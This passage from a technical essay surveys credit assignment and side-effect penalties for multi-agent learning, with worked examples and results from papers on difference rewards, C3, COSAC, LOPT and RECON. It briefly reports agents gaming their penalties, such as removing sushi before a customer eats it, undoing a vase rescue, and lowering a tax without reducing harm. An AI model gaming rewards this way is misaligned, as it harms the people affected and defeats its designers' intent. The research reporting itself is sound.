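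A similar-sounding condition, that any change benefiting every agent also raises G, guarantees much less. The agents' original individual rewards on the server meet this condition because they add up to G, yet the three agents still lose a quarter of the attainable value. Wolpert and Tumer give rush-hour traffic as an example. If the group's score is the sum of the drivers' scores, a change that helps every driver must improve it, but drivers who each pursue their own goal still produce a jam.

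Conversely, a factored system can improve while the sum of its members' rewards falls. Suppose one agent has 1 job on the server and the other two have 2 each. If the first agent adds a second job, G rises from 35 to 36 and that agent's difference reward rises from 3 to 4, but the other two agents' difference rewards each drop from 8 to 4. The sum of the rewards falls from 19 to 12, so a designer who monitored it might wrongly conclude that the group was doing worse.

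If factored rewards all lead to the same choices, the reason to prefer one is that agents can learn from it more easily. Wolpert and Tumer measure this by a reward's learnability,

λ_i = |∂g_i/∂z_i| / |∂g_i/∂z_−i|.

The numerator is how sensitive the reward is to agent i's own action, and the denominator is how sensitive it is to the other agents' actions. The two are like signal and noise. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures*, which applies the idea to networks of tiny components, argues for a difference reward because it has the same numerator as the shared score but should have a much smaller denominator.

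No reward can in general be both factored and perfectly learnable. A perfectly learnable reward depends only on the agent's own action, but whether taking a third job helps the group depends on how many jobs the other agents have. If they have 2 in total, the third job raises G from 32 to 35, and if they have 4, it lowers G from 36 to 35. A reward that did not depend on their jobs would treat the third job the same way in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

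### What to subtract

Wolpert and Tumer's Wonderful Life utility is

WLU_i = G(z) − G(z_−i, c_i),

where c_i is a fixed default action that replaces agent i's actual one. If the default is to do nothing, the second term is G without the agent. The name refers to the Frank Capra film whose hero sees the world as it would be if he had never lived. The default can be any action, since the second term never depends on what the agent really did.

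On the server, the default greatly affects learning. In the earlier example, one agent cuts back from 3 jobs to 2 while another goes from 3 to 5. The first agent's change helps the group, but the two changes together lower G.

| What the agent receives | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 27 | 20 | −7 |
| G minus G without the agent | −9 | −12 | −3 |
| G minus G with the agent at 2 jobs | −5 | 0 | +5 |

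With a default of 2 jobs, the agent's reward rises by 5, the same as if no other agent had changed. Subtracting what G would be without the agent instead removes only part of the noise. Near the best outcome it adds noise, because at 2 jobs each, a small change by another agent barely affects G but does affect the amount subtracted.

Removing the agent works better when the agents interact less. Wolpert and Tumer imagine a resident of Peoria, Illinois, whose reward is the gross domestic product of the United States. Somebody in Los Angeles adds practically the same amount to the total whether or not the Peoria resident exists, so that amount cancels in the subtraction. The three agents on the server share one queue, and the value of each job depends on every other job, so less cancels for them.

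Their Aristocrat utility replaces the single default with an average over the agent's own possible actions:

AU_i = G(z) − E[G(z_−i, a_i)],

where E is the average over a_i and the others' actions stay as they were. Suppose the others have 6 jobs and the agent chooses 2 or 3 jobs with equal probability. G is 32 or 27, with an average of 29.5, so the agent receives +2.5 for 2 jobs and −2.5 for 3. The sign shows at once whether an action was better or worse than the agent's usual behavior. If the designer subtracted G without the agent, the rewards would be −4 and −9. The difference of 5 would be the same, but the agent would have to try both actions to discover which was better.

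Under fairly mild approximations, the average gives the highest learnability of any such baseline. But Tumer and Agogino point out that the average depends on how often the agent chooses each action. When an agent starts to learn from this reward, it changes those frequencies, so the average is no longer correct. To work around this, they fix the probabilities in advance or use an average action as the default in the Wonderful Life utility.

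They tested these rewards on simulated rovers that collected tokens of different values on a grid. A token disappeared when a rover picked it up, and the most valuable ones lay in one corner. With 40 rovers, individual rewards produced worse results than random movement because all the rovers headed for that corner. A shared reward did slightly better, but the rovers learned slowly. The Wonderful Life utility did very well when it compared the outcome with one in which the rover was absent, and was nearly optimal when it replaced the rover's action with an average one instead. The average-action version's lead was clearer with 100 rovers.

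The same pattern appears in other simulations by this group. In Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, 100 agents each decided whether to include one faulty sensor in a set whose errors should cancel out. Agents with a shared reward struggled to learn and did worse than a simple search, while agents with the Aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 agents, the Aristocrat utility beat the search by a factor of up to 20.

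In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari assigned an agent to each of 20 items that had to fit into as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents rewarded with the Wonderful Life utility came within one bin of the best solution in 72% of runs, while agents given the shared reward did so in none. In another test, 100 agents chose music formats that were cheaper and more useful when others chose them too. Results were clearly worse when each agent's reward compared its choice with choosing no format than when the comparison was with choosing every format. Comparing with no format measures what the agent's participation adds, which makes it the natural default for an economist who wants to price an externality, but it need not be the best one for teaching an agent.

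All these simulations come from the researchers who proposed the rewards. Ben-Gal and Tong provide more independent evidence from language models. They trained copies of Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B model on school mathematics problems, with a router choosing among the agents' answers. With nine agents, a reward based on the effect of removing each agent led to faster learning than the shared reward (p = 0.000075), and training worked with steps twice as large. With three agents, they found no difference. This fits the theory that a shared reward becomes noisier as a team grows. It also suggests that a small team may gain little from working out individual contributions.

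### Benefits as well as harms

A difference reward includes an agent's whole effect on the others, good or bad, whereas a literal charge for harm would include only the bad part.

Suppose one of the agents can tidy up some files that all three use. Doing so lowers its own utility by 1 and raises that of each of the other two by 3, so G rises by 5. This harms nobody, so the agent is charged nothing. Its reward for tidying up is −1, so it will never do it, even though the group would gain. With a difference reward, it receives −1 + 3 + 3 = 5 and tidies up.

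A harm-only charge can also deter an agent from actions that benefit the group. Suppose an action raises the agent's utility by 1, raises a second agent's by 3 and lowers a third agent's by 2. The group gains 2. But if the designer charges the agent for the loss of 2 and gives no credit for the gain of 3, the agent ends up with −1 and won't take the action.

Pigou's own definition covers benefits as well as harms. He wrote of "services or disservices" to people outside a transaction who cannot be made to pay for the benefit or obtain compensation for the harm. Conversable Economist's *pigouvian taxes and bounties* (2017) quotes his recommendation of "bounties and taxes" as the two obvious remedies, although his name is now attached mainly to the taxes. On the server, each job only harms the others, so a charge for harm alone is the same as one that also counts benefits.

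Credits, like charges, can be too large. Pigou warned that if departing tenants could claim back the cost of improvements to a farm, they would have a reason to make improvements that cost more than they add to its value. An agent's credit should equal what the other agents gain, regardless of how much it spent.

### Harm to outsiders

So far, every harm has fallen on another agent whose jobs count in G. Suppose each job also costs outsiders 3, for example through noise from the server's cooling system. The total benefit to everyone is now

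X(12 − X) − 3X,

which is highest at X = 4.5, where it equals 20.25. If the designer leaves G as it was, agents with a shared reward still submit 6 jobs. G is 36, but outsiders lose 18, so only 18 remains. Agents with a difference reward make the same choice, because they respond to the same G. At the 9 jobs that the agents would submit without any charge, the outsiders' losses cancel the entire value.

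The charge per job can also cover harm to outsiders. At the new best outcome, each agent submits 1.5 jobs, so the other two submit 3 between them. An extra job then harms those two agents by 3 in total and outsiders by 3, so the right charge is 6. Adding 3 to the old charge of 4 would make it too high, because an extra job does less harm to the other agents when they have fewer jobs on the server.

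With a shared or difference reward, the designer has to subtract the outsiders' loss from G itself. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier case, where an agent lost 3 for each job it prepared. An agent accounts for its own preparation losses without the designer's help, but its reward reflects outsiders' losses only if the designer includes them.

### Penalties for side effects

Often the designer does not know who the outsiders are or what they value. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to deal with this by penalising an agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward as

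r − β · d(s, s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far the two states differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, a robot will walk around a vase instead of breaking it to save a few seconds, but will still break eggs to make an omelette.

The baseline resembles the term subtracted in a difference reward, but it matters much more. In a difference reward, any term outside the agent's control cancels when the agent compares two actions. The baseline would also cancel if the penalty credited improvements the same way it penalized losses. But these penalties either count only losses or treat every change as a loss, so the baseline determines what the agent is penalized for.

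One possible baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi changes the world irreversibly, and the penalty applies no matter who causes the change. The agent therefore took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it.

Another baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem, since the customer would have eaten anyway. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If that deviation carries any penalty, the agent collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call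 this offsetting.

"Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" recommends using as a baseline the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in its last step only. The agent then incurs the penalty for each action once and has no reason to undo a rescue. To catch delayed harm, such as from putting a vase on a conveyor belt, the calculation also has to project both the actual state and the baseline forward with the agent inactive. The paper measures the difference between them as the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

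Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, argue that these penalties depend on what the agent itself can still do, when what matters is how others fare. They instead multiply other agents' expected future rewards by a "caring coefficient" and add the result to the agent's own rewards. In one test, two agents needed the same key to build a box, and each lost 1 point for every step it took.

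| Weight on the second agent | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key meant a loss of 1 for the first agent and spared the second a loss of 90, so a weight slightly above 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the second go first, which only moved a loss of 8 from the second agent to the first. In a related test, too high a weight lowered the total because the first agent took large losses to spare the second smaller ones. Setting the weight too high is the same mistake as charging 8 per job on the server.

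Alamdari and colleagues also tried a harm-only version, which lowers the agent's reward if others end up worse off than at the start but gives no credit if they end up better off. They compared the versions in a setting where an agent plays with a doll and must leave it somewhere for the next agent. With full credit for benefits, the agent moved the doll closer to most of the others. In the harm-only version, it left the doll where it was because moving it would have made one of them worse off.

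These tests do not address the hardest practical problem, finding out what others value and putting it on a common scale. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the designer has a probability distribution over others' values. They also note that an agent may put off finishing its task forever if the penalty for its effects on others comes only at the end.

Later work has not produced a baseline that suits every case. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that doing nothing is not always safe and that offsetting is sometimes desirable. For instance, an agent that borrowed the only key should put it back, but a baseline that goes back only one step gives it no reason to. *Low impact agency* (2023) warns of the opposite problem: a baseline in which the agent never acted can lead it to reverse its earlier actions regardless of the harm this causes.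 *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) nevertheless adopts the one-step baseline and penalises only negative effects.

Researchers have mostly looked for side effects in language-model agents when testing finished models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) instead compares ways to train agents on examples of what they should not do. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant on new tasks where this was unclear.

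## Estimating each agent's effect on the others

To calculate an agent's exact penalty for harm, the designer needs to know what G would have been without that agent, which depends on what the other agents would have done.

When the three agents on the server submit 3 jobs each, the third agent's difference reward is 27 − 36 = −9, calculated as if the other two would still submit 3 jobs each without it. If they instead used the free capacity to raise their own earnings, they would submit 4 jobs each and G would be 32, so the third agent's effect would be 27 − 32 = −5. The difference reward gives an agent the right incentive when the others' choices don't depend on its own, but the designer needs the second calculation to estimate how much the group would gain from switching the agent off for good.

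Noise makes either number hard to measure. Suppose G varies at random between runs with a standard deviation of 5. At the best outcome, a third job from one agent lowers G by 1. If the designer runs the system n times with the extra job and n times without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5√(2/n). Reducing this to 0.5 takes 200 runs of each kind, and the designer must repeat the process for every agent and every action of interest. Zarov and colleagues trained nine agents without such estimates, so an estimate has to be useful enough to justify the extra runs.

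### Rewarding only the agent whose answer is used

When a router picks one answer from several agents, the designer can avoid estimating anything by rewarding only the agent whose answer the router used. Ben-Gal and Tong call this winner-take-all and calculate how much it misleads the agents. In their example, the router chooses between two agents and uses agent 1's answer 80% of the time. Agent 1's contribution is the average reward with both agents available minus the reward with only agent 2 available.

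| Whose answer is correct | Average shared reward | Winner-take-all pays agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Agent 1's only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Agent 2's only | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, the winner-take-all payment equals agent 1's contribution plus the reward it takes from agent 2. In the last row, agent 1 does harm by being available, because without it the router would always use the correct answer. Winner-take-all is an individual reward without a charge, so agent 1 is not penalized for this harm.

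The general result follows from a short calculation. Let U_i be agent i's expected reward under winner-take-all. Since the rule pays exactly one agent each time, these amounts add up to the expected G, and

U_i = E[G] − (the other agents' expected rewards).

An agent that learns to increase U_i is therefore increasing G minus whatever its competitors earn. The bias in its update equals the rate at which it takes reward from them. The bias disappears if the router ignores what the answers say, because an agent then can't influence its chance of selection. Ben-Gal and Tong simulated eight small systems for which they could calculate the updates exactly, and winner-take-all ended below shared reward in all eight. They could not statistically detect the bias in their measurements on language models.

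The alternative, which Ben-Gal and Tong call a contribution signal, subtracts from G an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own output. Since this can help only by reducing noise, they split the noise into three parts. The first remains no matter what the designer subtracts. The second grows with the distance between the amount subtracted and the best possible amount. The third comes from errors in the estimate and can exceed the noise that the subtraction removes.

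### Removing an agent

With a router, the designer can estimate an agent's contribution without generating new text, since the other agents have already answered, but only the selected answer receives a grade. Ben-Gal and Tong use a model to predict the grades of all the answers and correct its predictions whenever a real grade arrives. If the router picks an answer only 2% of the time, that answer is graded once in 50 runs on average, so the correction has to count fifty times as much. The estimate is right on average, but it can jump when one of these rare grades arrives.

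Noise was measured as the mean squared size of an agent's update relative to its size under a shared reward, so a value below 1 means less noise than under a shared reward. With three agents and a learned router, the removal estimate scored 1.90 early in training and 15.4 at the end, when the router had become confident and rarely picked some of the answers. The true contribution, obtained by grading every answer afterwards, scored 0.26 and 0.48, so nearly all the noise came from the estimate.

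They then built a hybrid signal that leaves out the division by small probabilities where it did the most damage. The hybrid no longer measures what an agent contributed, but its average update is still correct, and its noise fell to 0.73. The three agents still did not learn better. Over seven training runs, their accuracy on school mathematics problems rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points with the hybrid, 3.4 with the removal estimate and 4.6 with a shared reward. All four predictions that Ben-Gal and Tong had registered about this training failed.

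Larger teams stand to gain more from the removal estimate, because its noise falls relative to the shared reward's as agents are added. For one of the roles tested, its noise before training was 0.41 times the shared reward's with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. A test of whether this mattered used teams of nine in which copies of the same agent learned from different signals side by side. The router picked at random, so every answer had a one in nine chance of being chosen and the corrections stayed moderate. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points and, in brackets, the number of copies that ended more than 5 points below the untrained agent.

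| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

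At the three lowest rates, the copy trained on the removal estimate beat the one trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. With each signal at its best rate, the removal estimate gained 5.5 points more than the shared reward, though the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20. It beat winner-take-all in only 21 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance (p = 0.071). However, the random router favors winner-take-all by removing the bias.

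These results apply to a plain update rule. Many training programs also rescale the rewards within each group of attempts, as the GRPO method does. With that rescaling, the hybrid signal was almost twice as noisy as the shared reward.

If the agents work in sequence, removing one means running the later ones again. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents CCPO, a method for training pairs of language models in which a Thinker writes out its reasoning and a Solver reads it and answers. The Solver also answers from the question alone. The Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the score of the solo answer, so the Thinker gets no credit when the Solver would have succeeded anyway and loses credit when it spoils a correct answer. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so its reward combines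 the joint and solo scores instead.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, CCPO beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points when used with GRPO on four base models. Results on other tests were mixed. On the AMC23 contest, one model scored 35% with CCPO and 25% with a shared reward, while another scored 45% with CCPO and 57.5% with a shared reward. All the scores come from single training runs, and CCPO used extra computation to grade the solo answers. There may also have been little credit to assign, since accuracy on MATH500 fell by only 1.4 to 4.6 points when Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from three of the trained pairs.

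*The Trace Is the State*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), objects that a Solver with no message to read is in a situation it would never meet in the team. Its solo score may be low only because it is used to getting help, and more reruns wouldn't correct that. But the solo score is the same for every message the Thinker might have written, so the error changes the credit for each message by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking. It therefore shouldn't distort what the Thinker learns, at least before Li and colleagues rescale the credit. The error does matter if the designer compares credit between agents, for example to decide which one to drop.

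### Replacing one message and finishing the run

Chen and colleagues keep every agent in place and change a single message. Their method, C3, returns to the point where an agent wrote the message and samples several alternatives from that agent. It inserts each alternative into the record and lets the rest of the team finish the task several times. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

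Suppose an agent writes four alternative plans, and the team tries to finish the task four times with each. If the plans lead to 4, 3, 1 and 0 successes, their success rates are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Each plan's credit is its success rate minus the average rate of the other three. The best plan's credit is therefore 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the worst plan's is 0 − 2/3 = −2/3.

The cost is 16 partial runs for this one message. If B is the number of runs, n the number of alternatives and σ² the variance of the reward after any given alternative, the variance of the estimated credit is

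σ²n² / (B(n − 1)),

which is σ²/3 in the example. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, and the noise that Chen and colleagues measured in teams with 2 to 10 decision points stayed within 10% of it. But a larger team has more messages to evaluate. If the designer divides 8 runs among five messages, there are fewer than two runs per message on average, and a message with only one alternative has nothing to be compared with.

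In long chains, an early message may also make little difference to the result. Chen and colleagues tested this by ranking alternative opening messages for a team twice, using half of the runs each time. The rank correlation between the two halves was 0.64 in a two-agent chain, 0.15 with five agents and 0.01 with ten. Noise roughly doubled between the shortest and longest chains, while the real differences between alternatives shrank by a factor of about 25. With ten agents and that many runs, the estimate was unbiased but useless for ranking opening messages.

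The main alternative to rerunning is a critic, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from a message. In the two-agent chain, Chen and colleagues compared both methods with a reference based on 16 fresh runs for each alternative. C3 used 4 runs for each, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29, and it still scored lower than C3 with four times as much data. The correlation between two references was only 0.73, so C3's score was close to the highest this test allowed.

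C3 also gave good results when Chen and colleagues used it to train a two-agent team, in which one agent plans and the other solves. For each problem, the shared reward used eight complete runs (16 messages), while C3 used two plans with four solutions each (10 messages). With short answers, the team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 74.5% for a shared reward and 69.3% for a critic. On the easier GSM8K problems, C3 and the shared reward tied at 93.4%. In a second test with longer answers, C3 raised the average score by 2.3 points and the critic raised it by 1.2, but the researchers trained only one model with each method.

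Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, only C3 explicitly estimates the counterfactual value of individual messages. C3 must be able to restore everything that could affect the rest of the run. If an agent has changed a database or sent an email, restoring the earlier text does not undo that action. Chen and colleagues therefore require the record to include tool results, stored memory and decisions about which agent acts next. Components that behave randomly may instead draw again from the same distribution.

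In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a later survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) proves that without such restoration a text record may not even show whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose a hidden condition holds half the time. An agent uses tool A when it holds and tool B when it doesn't, and every run succeeds. Perhaps A always works and B works only when the condition is absent, which would make A the better tool. Or perhaps B always works and A works only when the condition is present, which would make B better. The records are identical in both cases, so more data of the same kind can't show which tool is better.

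### Learning a model of the reward

Researchers who trained robots or game-playing agents often couldn't restore an earlier moment, so they relied on critics. The best-known method is COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. It trains one critic, Q, to predict the group's reward from everyone's actions. Agent i's credit is

Q(a) − Σ π_i(b) Q(a_−i, b),

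where the sum runs over the actions b that the agent could have taken, π_i(b) is the probability of each one, and a_−i stands for the other agents' actions. This is the Aristocrat utility with a learned Q in place of the real G. The designer doesn't need any reruns, but the critic must cover every combination of actions. With 4 actions each, 10 agents have about a million combinations. Other methods from the same period, known as value factorization, built the group's value from a separate function for each agent. That made learning easier but limited how the agents' effects could combine.

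It is also impractical to list all the messages a language model might write, as COMA's sum requires. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, group similar outputs together and fit a simple model of the reward,

G ≈ φ_1(a_1) + φ_2(a_2) + … + φ_K(a_K),

where a_k is the type of output that agent k produced and φ_k is the amount the model credits to it. Fitting this takes a single regression on runs the designer already has.

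The method, also called COSAC, then estimates how each agent influenced the ones after it. It samples continuations from the later agents, some following the agent's real output and some following an alternative output, and scores both sets with the fitted model. An agent's credit has a direct part from its own φ and an indirect part from the changes it causes in later agents' outputs. Sampling the continuations takes computing time, but the designer doesn't have to evaluate any more results, which is useful when evaluation means running a robot or paying for an expert judgment.

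The error comes from the model's assumption that contributions add up. On the server, suppose each agent submits 1 or 3 jobs with equal probability. Choosing 3 rather than 1 raises G by 8 if the others submit 2 jobs in total, changes nothing if they submit 4, and lowers G by 8 if they submit 6. These effects average to zero, so the additive model assigns the same value to 1 and 3 jobs. An agent that acts last and can see the others' jobs therefore learns nothing from the model about which to choose. Adding a term for each pair of agents would fix this, because the agents on the server interact only in pairs.

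Deshmukh and colleagues found the same weakness in a two-agent game whose reward depends on whether the agents' numbers are both odd or both even. With the additive model, the agents' average shortfall during training was 0.144, worse than the 0.104 with a shared reward. Adding pair terms reduced it to 0.084, but the number of terms grows quickly if larger groups also interact.

Each method received the same number of reward evaluations in simulated teams whose agents act in sequence. The table shows the average shortfall from the best attainable reward, on a scale where 0 is best.

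| Method | 2 agents | 6 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.263 | 0.273 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.107 | 0.102 |

As in Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments, individual credit helped only in the larger teams. C3 did worst because it used many of its allotted runs for reruns, which left fewer for learning.

This seems to contradict the results for C3 on mathematics problems, but the conditions differed. In Chen and colleagues' test, C3 used the same eight evaluations per problem as the other methods, and its reruns required less new text because they shared a beginning. Reruns are worthwhile with two agents and an exact check of the answer that takes little compute, but not with ten agents and a limited number of evaluations. Each method also came out ahead in a comparison run by its own developers.

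The evidence for COSAC is weaker on real language models. When a team of four small models answered ten science questions and was rewarded for correct consensus, COSAC's average reward over training was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for a shared reward and 0.56 for C3. When the reward depended on individual correctness instead, the shared reward scored slightly higher at the end. In a four-stage programming team, COSAC cut the average shortfall during training by 61% compared with a shared reward. That result just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and one of the ten tasks accounts for 81% of the gain in average reward. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so COSAC's benefit was mostly faster learning.

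### Averaging over every possible group

Removing an agent from the full team measures only what it adds when everyone else is there. Two agents that can each do the whole job would both get zero credit. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that no single number per agent can account for the value of every group unless the agents never interact. On the server, an agent with 3 jobs produces 27 alone, but two such agents together produce 36 rather than 54.

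The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with this by averaging what each agent adds over all the orders in which the agents could join. With 3 jobs each, the first agent to join adds 27, the second adds 9 and the third lowers the total by 9. Each agent gets the average, 9, and the three rewards add up to the G of 27.

But 9 is also what each agent earned before the designer introduced any charge. On this server, the Shapley value always equals the original individual reward, x(12 − t − x), whatever the number of jobs. When two agents slow each other down, the Shapley value divides the total damage equally between them, which leaves each with the loss it already suffered. The difference reward instead charges each agent for the total damage. Equal division looks fair, but agents paid their Shapley values would submit 9 jobs in total instead of 6 and lose a quarter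 of the attainable value.

Ben-Gal and Tong's theory suggests fixing this by filling each absent agent's place with that agent's usual behavior instead of removing it. Every comparison then preserves the average update of a shared reward, and so does the Shapley average of these comparisons. When the designer removes agents, only the comparison with the otherwise complete team is guaranteed to preserve that update. In the server example, if the other two agents reliably submit 2 jobs each, the agent's best choice under this version is also 2.

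SHARP, a 2026 method for training teams of language models, assigns credit by Shapley values, according to Chen and colleagues' comparison of methods. A major obstacle to this approach is the number of groups to evaluate. Three agents form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and ten form 1,024, so designers usually have to work from a sample. Ben-Gal and Tong suggest training one model to predict the reward from a random subset of the agents' outputs. The model can then estimate the value of any group without further runs.

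### Training a separate tax-setter

The designer can also let another learning agent find the charges. In LOPT (Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax), which Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, describe, a tax planner observes the whole environment and every agent's action. It takes a percentage of each agent's reward and divides the proceeds among the agents, so agent i receives

r_i − θ_i r_i + δ_i Σ θ_j r_j,

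where r_i is its original reward, θ_i its tax rate and δ_i its share of the proceeds. The planner's own reward is the sum of the agents' original rewards. It learns by trial and error which taxes raise that sum while the agents learn to respond to them. A penalty on the planner discourages it from collecting much more than it pays out, or the reverse.

Hua and colleagues justify the method with a formula for the ideal tax, but the sign in the main text is wrong. They define an agent's externality as the welfare lost when it deviates, which is total welfare under the best joint action minus total welfare after the deviation. The printed formula adds this loss to the agent's reward. On the server, an agent that goes from 2 jobs to 3 would earn 15 + 1 = 16 instead of 12, so it would be rewarded for the damage. In an appendix proof, they subtract the same amount as a tax, which is evidently what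 they intended.

Correcting the sign isn't enough to discourage the third job, because the agent would still earn 15 − 1 = 14. Total welfare falls by only 1 because the agent's own gain of 3 offsets most of the harm of 4 to the others. A Pigouvian charge must cover the full harm, which leaves the agent with 15 − 4 = 11. But the experiments don't depend on this formula, because the planner chooses its rates by trial and error.

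In the first test, Escape Room, an agent earns 10 for opening a door, but only if enough others are pulling a lever. Each agent that pulls the lever loses 1, so none has a reason to do it. The best total is 10 − 1 = 9 with two agents, and 8 with three agents, two of which must pull the lever. (The text gives these two totals in the opposite order.) In the two-agent version, if the planner moves 4 from the agent at the door to the agent at the lever, they end up with 6 and 3, and both have a reason to cooperate. LOPT reached the best total in both versions and finished in a single step. Agents without taxes failed completely. LIO, an earlier method in which agents learn to reward one another, came close to the best total but was less stable.

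The second test, Cleanup, is harder. Agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing if nobody cleans up the waste, and cleaning earns no reward. With two agents, LOPT came close to the best total, and with five, it did better than three other methods. In one run with five agents, one only cleaned, two only picked, and two alternated. The planner taxed the pickers heavily and gave the cleaner extra reward.

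LOPT doesn't need reruns or a formula for harm, but it gives the designer little assurance that the charges are right. Hua and colleagues' proof that the planner approaches the ideal tax assumes that the other agents' influence stays fixed, which leaves out much of the difficulty. The planner also has to relearn its tax rates as the agents change. An agent may learn to lower its tax without reducing the harm, a problem with any charge based on an estimate.

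### Dividing a penalty for joint side effects

Sometimes the designer can measure the total harm but not which agents caused it. In a warehouse, one robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor without harm, but several at once block the corridor for human workers. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents RECON, a method that divides the penalty for this joint harm among the robots.

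Each robot first plans its own task without considering side effects. A central monitor then calculates the joint penalty R for the combined plans. For each robot, RECON looks for the lowest penalty, m_i, that could have resulted if only the things under that robot's control had been different, such as the size of its shelf. The robot's blame score is

b_i = ½(R* + R − m_i),

where R* is the largest penalty possible. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) RECON then divides R in proportion to these scores. Finally, each robot makes a new plan that puts its task first and avoids penalties as far as the task allows.

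Suppose two robots incur a joint penalty of 6 and the largest possible penalty is 10. The first robot could have reduced the penalty to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, while the second could not have reduced it at all. Their scores are ½(10 + 4) = 7 and ½(10 + 0) = 5, so the first receives a penalty of 3.5 and the second 2.5. Penalizing only the avoidable harm would give them 4 and 0. RECON's shares add up to the joint penalty, but they include a penalty for a robot that could not have helped. This error matters less here than it would on the server, because the robots consider penalties only after their tasks.

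Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings and on two real robots. The real robots' delivery routes made some side effects unavoidable. Without any penalty, the robots were in a harmful state 40% of the time. A difference reward reduced this to 39%, and a version of Alamdari and colleagues' considerate reward raised it to 47%. RECON reduced it to 10%, but the version tested also trained a model to predict penalties in situations the robots had not yet encountered. The other two methods had no such model, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from how RECON assigns blame.

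With 100 simulated robots in a warehouse, RECON took about 12 minutes to compute, compared with 10 for the difference reward. In a simulated kitchen, RECON took nearly three and a half hours and the difference reward just under three. RECON can divide the penalty only if the monitor already has a model of which combinations of actions cause harm and how much. The designer must supply this model or learn it from people's feedback.

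## Whether the agents settle on a good outcome

Under a shared reward or a difference reward, the best joint outcome is always an equilibrium, but the agents may not reach it. Whether they do depends on how bad the other equilibria are and on how the agents adjust to one another. Under some other rewards, no stable outcome exists.

Suppose two agents each choose one of two machines. The first earns 1 if they choose the same machine, and the second earns 1 if they choose different ones. Whatever they choose, one of them earns nothing and would gain by switching. If the agents may choose at random, there is an equilibrium in which each tosses a coin, and John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium when random choices are allowed. But a designer usually wants the agents to settle on definite choices. An equilibrium in which they do is called pure,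 and from here on "equilibrium" means a pure one.

### Potential games

In the game with two machines, the agents' improvements lead round in a circle. This can't happen in a potential game, where a single function Φ of everyone's actions tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever agent i switches from action b to action a while the others' actions z_−i stay the same,

g_i(a, z_−i) − g_i(b, z_−i) = Φ(a, z_−i) − Φ(b, z_−i).

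An agent that raises its own reward therefore raises Φ by the same amount. If the agents have finitely many options and move one at a time, Φ can't rise forever, so they eventually stop at an equilibrium. The highest point of Φ is also an equilibrium.

A shared reward creates a potential game in which Φ is G. A difference reward does too, because the term it subtracts from G doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

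A potential guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is a good one. The server is a potential game even with the original individual rewards, where

Φ = 12X − (sum of x_i²) − (sum of x_i x_j over all pairs of agents).

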